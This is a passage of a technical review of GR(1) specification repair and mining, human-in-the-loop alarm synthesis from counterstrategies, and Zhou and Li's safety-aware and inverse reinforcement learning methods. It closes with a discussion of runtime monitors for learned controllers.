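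Another solution is to change the synthesis algorithm. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* adds the requirement that the system must not stop the environment from meeting its assumptions. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, likewise synthesize systems that do not exploit the loophole even where the specification permits it. Conner and colleagues encountered the problem in practice when they synthesized robot controllers. Some strategies for realizable specifications entered cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal, so they recommend auditing every strategy before using it.

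### Later miners

Alur and colleagues replaced Li's fixed templates with patterns computed from the counterstrategy. Their program looks for sets of states in the graph that every path must visit, or in which every path eventually stays. It then describes those states by their input values, using only signals the user selected, and negates the result. The resulting assumptions are the weakest of their form for those signals. The program also searches several combinations of assumptions, while Li's keeps every formula it adds unless the user intervenes.

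One of their examples is a lift that must visit all three floors infinitely often but may move up only when someone presses a button. The environment wins by never pressing any. From three candidates, the program found the natural repair, G F (b1 ∨ b2 ∨ b3), which says that someone presses a button infinitely often. Li's five templates have at most two blanks, so his miner would have to propose a different assumption, such as the stronger G F (b1 ∨ b2). But deriving patterns from the counterstrategy does not ensure that the assumptions make sense. For the request example, Alur and colleagues' program also produced two repairs that in effect forbid the environment from ever using the clear signal.

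Other papers changed how to generate the candidates or how to search through them. *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (2016) derives candidates from a logical explanation of why a play of the counterstrategy violates the guarantees. *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz, Ringert and Shalom, 2019) presents two algorithms, one that can suggest many repairs but may miss some, and another that is complete but suggests only one.

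All these methods need the guarantees in advance. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a tool, GR1MINE, to mine both assumptions and guarantees. The tool's input is a set of good and bad traces, each ending in a loop that repeats forever, so even a short trace can violate a fairness condition. Good traces must satisfy the mined specification, and bad ones must satisfy its assumptions but violate a guarantee. GR1MINE keeps the GR(1) form fixed and fills it in using a SAT solver, a program that solves Boolean constraints, trying the simplest formulas first.

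Kouteili and colleagues tested GR1MINE on 120 benchmarks. Each had 20 good and 20 bad traces of six steps and a time limit of three minutes. GR1MINE solved 98, including all 60 that came from GR(1) specifications, and all 98 mined specifications were realizable. ATLAS, a miner for general LTL, solved 51, and 12 of its formulas were unrealizable. One of these required a buffer to ensure that a sender eventually makes a request, which the buffer cannot control. GR1MINE avoids such mistakes by allowing only outputs in the fairness guarantees and only inputs in the fairness assumptions.

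Solving a benchmark here means finding a specification that separates 40 short traces. Many different formulas can do this, so the mined specification may differ considerably from the one that produced the traces. The method also needs traces labeled as good or bad, and in these tests the labels came from the original specification. The mined specifications are realizable, but that does not show that they are well-separated. GR1MINE allows outputs in its safety assumptions, so a system might still win by breaking one, and Kouteili and colleagues report no test for this.

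## From human handover to requirements for learned controllers

An assumption mined from a counterstrategy can also be used to warn a human operator. If a self-driving car is safe only as long as other cars avoid certain moves, a program can watch for those moves and alert the driver when one occurs. Li developed this idea with Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia in chapter 9 of the dissertation. Their *human-in-the-loop controller* has three parts: an automatic controller, a human operator, and an advisory component that decides when the human must take over. They had in mind the "Level 3" cars that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration described in 2013, in which the driver can leave all safety-critical functions to the car but must be available for occasional control.

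Li sets four criteria for such a controller:

- *Monitoring*: the advisory component relies only on what has already happened, up to the environment's latest input, and never on predictions.
- *Minimally intervening*: it keeps down a cost that combines the probability of a failure with the burden of human control.
- *Prescient*: the alarm comes at least T steps before an unsafe state, where T is the human's response time.
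- *Conditionally correct*: the automatic controller stays out of unsafe states as long as there is no alarm, and for T − 1 steps after one.

*Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014), the published version of the chapter, cites driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, so the right T depends on how long a step lasts.

### Finding the alarm conditions

The method starts from the counterstrategy graph of an unrealizable specification and looks for the cheapest places to interrupt it:

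1. Mark the failing states. These are states where the environment's next move leaves the system no legal output, and states on a loop where the environment can hold the game forever.
2. Shrink each loop to a single state, so that the graph has no cycles.
3. Remove the failing states and every state within T − 1 steps of one, because an alarm there would come too late.
4. Give each remaining edge a weight.
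5. Find a *minimum cut*, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that separates the initial states from the failing ones.
6. Turn each edge of the cut into a condition G (a → ¬X b), which means that in situation a the environment does not make move b. Synthesize the automatic controller under these conditions, and sound the alarm when the environment violates one.

An edge into a failing state has weight 1. Any other edge has the weight

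penalty × distance / number of moves

where the user chooses the penalty, the distance is the number of steps from the edge's starting state to the nearest failing state, and the last number counts the environment's legal moves there. With a penalty of ½, an edge that starts two steps from failure in a state with four legal moves costs ½ × 2 / 4 = 0.25. The distance makes early alarms more expensive, since the human then has to drive for longer. Dividing by the number of moves reflects an assumption that the environment picks each legal move with equal probability. Li says that other probabilities would work too but does not try any.

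As printed, step 3 deletes too much. Deleting a state also deletes the edges into it, and the cut may need those edges. In the one-input example with T = 1, only the three initial states remain, with no edges between them, although Li gives the three deleted edges as a solution. The method works if those edges lead to the end point of the cut instead of being deleted.

The warning can also be one step shorter than T, because the count of T steps begins before the move that triggers the alarm. With T = 1, that move may already lead into a failing state, so an engineer who wants one full step of warning has to set T = 2.

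### The car-following case

Li's main example has a road with two lanes and ten regions. Car A, the automatic one, must keep car B in view without hitting anything, and car C can cut in and block both its view and its path. At the start, A is in region 4, B in region 6 and C in region 1. For T = 1 the method produces three conditions, all about the first move from this position:

| B moves to | C moves to | In the dissertation | In the 2014 paper |
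|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 6 (stays) | 3 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 6 (stays) | 5 | Required | Forbidden |

The third condition in the dissertation is missing its "not", but Li and colleagues print it correctly. Under the printed rules, B and C each have three legal moves from the starting position, which makes nine combinations. Without the "not", eight of them would set off the alarm, and the ninth, which the alarm is meant to catch, would not.

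Even the correct conditions cover three of the nine combinations. If all nine are equally likely, as the cost formula assumes, the driver must take over on the first step in a third of runs. "Minimally intervening" therefore means only that no other cut has a lower total weight. Alarms can still be frequent, and the total does not account for how likely the cars are to reach each edge.

In the dissertation's other example, a car has to cross a hallway that a second car can block by mirroring its movements. Both examples are calculations on a small grid and involve no driver.

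### What the theorem leaves out

Li proves that the algorithm produces either a fully automatic controller or one that meets all four criteria. The proof requires every failing state to be at least T steps from the start. Li and colleagues add that the counterstrategy must force a failure as quickly as possible. Otherwise the environment might have a faster route to failure that is not in the graph, and the warning would come late.

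The theorem does not guarantee anything about what happens once the human is in control. Li models the operator as a machine with the same inputs and outputs as the automatic controller but otherwise does not restrict its behavior. The 2014 paper leaves better driver models to future work. Neither text discusses a deeper difficulty. A counterstrategy defeats *every* system with those outputs, so a human limited to them will also lose if the environment follows the counterstrategy. Handing over helps only if the other cars are less hostile than those in the model, or if the driver can see or do something that the model omits, such as looking past car C.

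To let the human hand control back, Li suggests recording the states from which the automatic controller can succeed for the next T steps whatever the environment does. When the cars reach one of these states, the controller offers to take over again.

### An alarm that has to sound

The one-input example shows what can go wrong when every condition has to be one that a monitor can check. Its original assumption is G F ¬x, and its guarantees are G (¬x → ¬y) and G F y. The repair in chapter 8 was G F x. As Li notes, no monitor can tell whether this holds. The chapter 9 method instead gives three conditions, which require x to be true at the next step after each of these combinations:

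x ∧ y,  ¬x ∧ ¬y,  x ∧ ¬y

The only combination left is ¬x ∧ y, which the first guarantee forbids. So as long as the system satisfies that guarantee, x must be true at every step after the first.

Li does not say so, but an environment that behaves exactly as specified must eventually set off the alarm, because the original assumption makes x false infinitely often. Nothing need be wrong when this happens, since a controller that copies x to y can continue without a human as long as x keeps becoming true again.

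The new conditions also make synthesis too easy. They contradict the original assumption whenever the system keeps its first guarantee, so a controller that leaves y off forever satisfies the combined specification without achieving G F y.

Any alarm for a missing fairness condition can be false, because no finite record refutes such a condition. The car-following alarms have a firmer basis, because losing sight of car B is a safety violation, which happens at a definite step.

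### Li's later work on learning from demonstrations

The dissertation does not cover learned systems, and the future work proposed in its last chapter does not include machine learning. Li proposes combining the two trace miners and using mined assumptions to design large systems one component at a time, so that an assumption about one component becomes a guarantee for its neighbour. Li also wants to extend the methods to software, distributed systems, analog circuits and control systems with real-valued signals.

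Li took it up later at Boston University, in a series of papers with Weichao Zhou about controllers that learn from an expert's demonstrations. Such a controller follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state. In reinforcement learning, a program searches for the policy that earns the most *reward*, a number that a designer attaches to states or actions. Inverse reinforcement learning first infers the reward from demonstrations. Like a mined formula in the dissertation, the inferred reward is a guess at what somebody wanted.

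Zhou and Li (2017) showed in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* that this guess can turn out badly even when every demonstration is good. In their first example, an agent crosses a 64-cell grid and moves at random 20% of the time. The expert's own policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, but all 10,000 demonstrations happened to avoid those cells. The policy learned from these demonstrations had an 82.6% chance of doing so. The inferred reward was high at the goal but hardly distinguished the unsafe cells from their neighbours, because no demonstration had entered an unsafe cell.

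Their remedy needs a safety formula from the user, for example that the probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps is at most 20%. The program does not mine this formula. It infers how much each of a given list of state features contributes to the reward, in a loop:

1. Learn a policy from the demonstrations.
2. Use a model checker to compute its probability of violating the formula.
3. If this is too high, collect a counterexample, a set of unsafe paths whose combined probability exceeds the limit.
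4. Choose new reward weights that favour the expert over the policies found so far, and the safe policies over the counterexamples. After each unsafe policy, give more importance to safety.

With a limit of 20%, the new policy had a 19.0% chance of entering an unsafe cell, and with a limit of 5% it had a 4.2% chance. A second test was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. A violation was a lean of 20 degrees or more to one side while the cart was at least 0.3 units from the centre on that side:

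| Policy | Chance of a violation | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.1% | 165 |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 |
| Limit of 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |

The safest possible policy lets the pole fall. The others show that a policy can be made much safer with fairly little loss of performance, up to a point. In a third test, a car had to climb out of a valley without speeding near the top, and a limit of 20% was so strict that the car never got out.

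Zhou and Li prove that the resulting policy satisfies the formula if the starting policy does, and that it is at least as close to the expert as the starting policy is. In the worst case, the result is the starting policy itself. For the cart and the car, the model checker used a finite model built from sampled data because the true dynamics were unknown. The guarantee covers that model, and how far it holds for the cart depends on the model's accuracy.

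### Filling in a reward

Of these papers, *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) comes closest to the dissertation's templates. An engineer writes the reward as a short program with blanks, and a learning algorithm fills them in from demonstrations. The blanks stand for numbers, not for signals as in the dissertation. In one maze, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The engineer lists the events that matter, and the algorithm sets the reward or penalty for each.

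The reward amounts are easy to get wrong. If the reward for picking up the key is larger than the penalty for dropping it, the agent can collect reward forever by doing both in turn. The engineer therefore adds constraints, for example that no event may have a larger reward than reaching the goal. Within these constraints, the program searches for amounts that make high-reward trajectories hard to tell apart from the expert's.

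With ten demonstrations, this approach produced good policies in three kinds of maze after less training than was needed with the mazes' default reward, which the agent receives only on completing the task. In the key-and-door maze, two standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning scored close to zero. A single demonstration was enough for two of the mazes, but in the hardest maze the results dropped sharply with fewer than six. In one maze, numbers chosen at random to satisfy all the constraints, without using the demonstrations, made training slower than the default reward did.

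Still, much of the specification comes from the engineer, who has to know in advance that keys and doors matter. The same is true in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022), where the engineer supplies an automaton that issues rewards as it changes state, and a few demonstrations determine the size of each reward.

### When the best fit is the wrong task

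A reward can fit the demonstrations without capturing the task. Zhou and Li (2024) formalize this in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They define a task by a set of acceptable policies and an ordering of all policies from worse to better, and they call a reward *task-aligned* if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one. Even with unlimited data, the reward that best fits the demonstrations may not be task-aligned.

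Their method therefore keeps a set of rewards under which the expert does well, though not necessarily best. A policy's *regret* under a reward is the gap between its score and the best possible score. One part of the program searches the set for the reward with the largest regret, and another adjusts the policy to reduce that regret. The final policy should do reasonably well under every reward in the set, including the aligned ones.

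This is similar to the version-space idea in the dissertation, although Zhou and Li do not make the comparison. Training against the whole set is more cautious than the approach of Li's assumption miner, which keeps the first candidate it tries that fits.

In maze tests with ten demonstrations, and sometimes only one, the method needed less training than the standard ones. It also did better when the demonstrations came from a maze with a different layout. On four simulated robots, where the program had to learn from stored data without exploring, Zhou and Li added the method to an existing algorithm called RECOIL. The average score rose on three robots and stayed at 108.40 on the fourth. The largest rise was from 80.84 to 92.94, on a robot called HalfCheetah.

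A weakness of the theory is its assumption that the set contains a task-aligned reward. Zhou and Li acknowledge that users usually cannot tell which rewards are aligned, and suggest adjusting the size of the set according to the results, which someone then has to judge. This was easy in the experiments because each environment had a built-in reward that served as the correct answer.

Li has continued in this direction, receiving a US National Science Foundation grant in 2024 for research on "specification-guided imitation learning" (Boston University, 2024). Stanton's *BU ENG Researcher Wenchao Li Receives Prestigious NSF CAREER Award* describes it as a five-year grant for work on a new machine-learning paradigm.

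### From circuits to learned controllers

None of these papers applies the dissertation's miners to a learned controller. Their methods infer rewards, and a person supplies the formula or the program outline. We can only infer how much the miners would help.

Runtime monitors should carry over most easily, because a monitor reads inputs and outputs and works the same way whether the controller is a circuit or a neural network. A controller trained on demonstrations also depends on assumptions about its surroundings, such as that other cars drive roughly as they did in the training data. If an engineer can write such an assumption as a formula, a monitor can report when the assumption no longer holds.

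However, the guarantee behind the chapter 9 alarm does not extend to trained policies. In chapter 9, no alarm means that the controller is working correctly, because the synthesis tool built it to satisfy the specification under exactly the assumptions that the monitor checks. Training does not build a policy this way, so when the monitor raises no alarm, the environment has kept to its assumptions but the policy may still fail.

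Engineers could also mine readable rules from a controller's behaviour before and after retraining and compare them, much as SAM compares a good run with a bad one. But SAM drops a rule after a single exception, and many learned policies choose their actions partly at random. A rule that holds 99% of the time would be lost, although it may be the most informative one. Formulas with probabilities, like the safety limits in the 2017 paper, avoid this problem, and *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) is about inferring them. Another weakness of mining is that many formulas can fit the same examples. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) addresses this by having the learner use queries to distinguish between them.

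The main obstacles are the Boolean signals and finite state spaces that the dissertation relies on. Li had to divide the road into ten regions to make car-following a finite problem, and Zhou and Li had to build a finite model of the pole on the cart from samples. Such models grow quickly, which slows checking. In the grid example, checking one policy took 1.4 seconds with 64 states and about 23 seconds with 4,096. Li and colleagues also say the alarm method is limited because it must build the whole counterstrategy graph.

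Choosing the variables may be harder still. A circuit's source code lists its signals, and in the car-following example the controller receives the region that car B is in. A controller that drives by camera receives pixels, none of which means "car B is in region 8". Another program has to infer the region from the image, and if it gets the region wrong, a monitor can report no problem when the cars are about to collide. Zhou and Li avoid this problem in their mazes by assuming that an expert supplies a function that recognizes events such as unlocking a door. For a requirement like "drive considerately", no one has a list of the events to recognize, so there is nothing to fill in a template's blanks.
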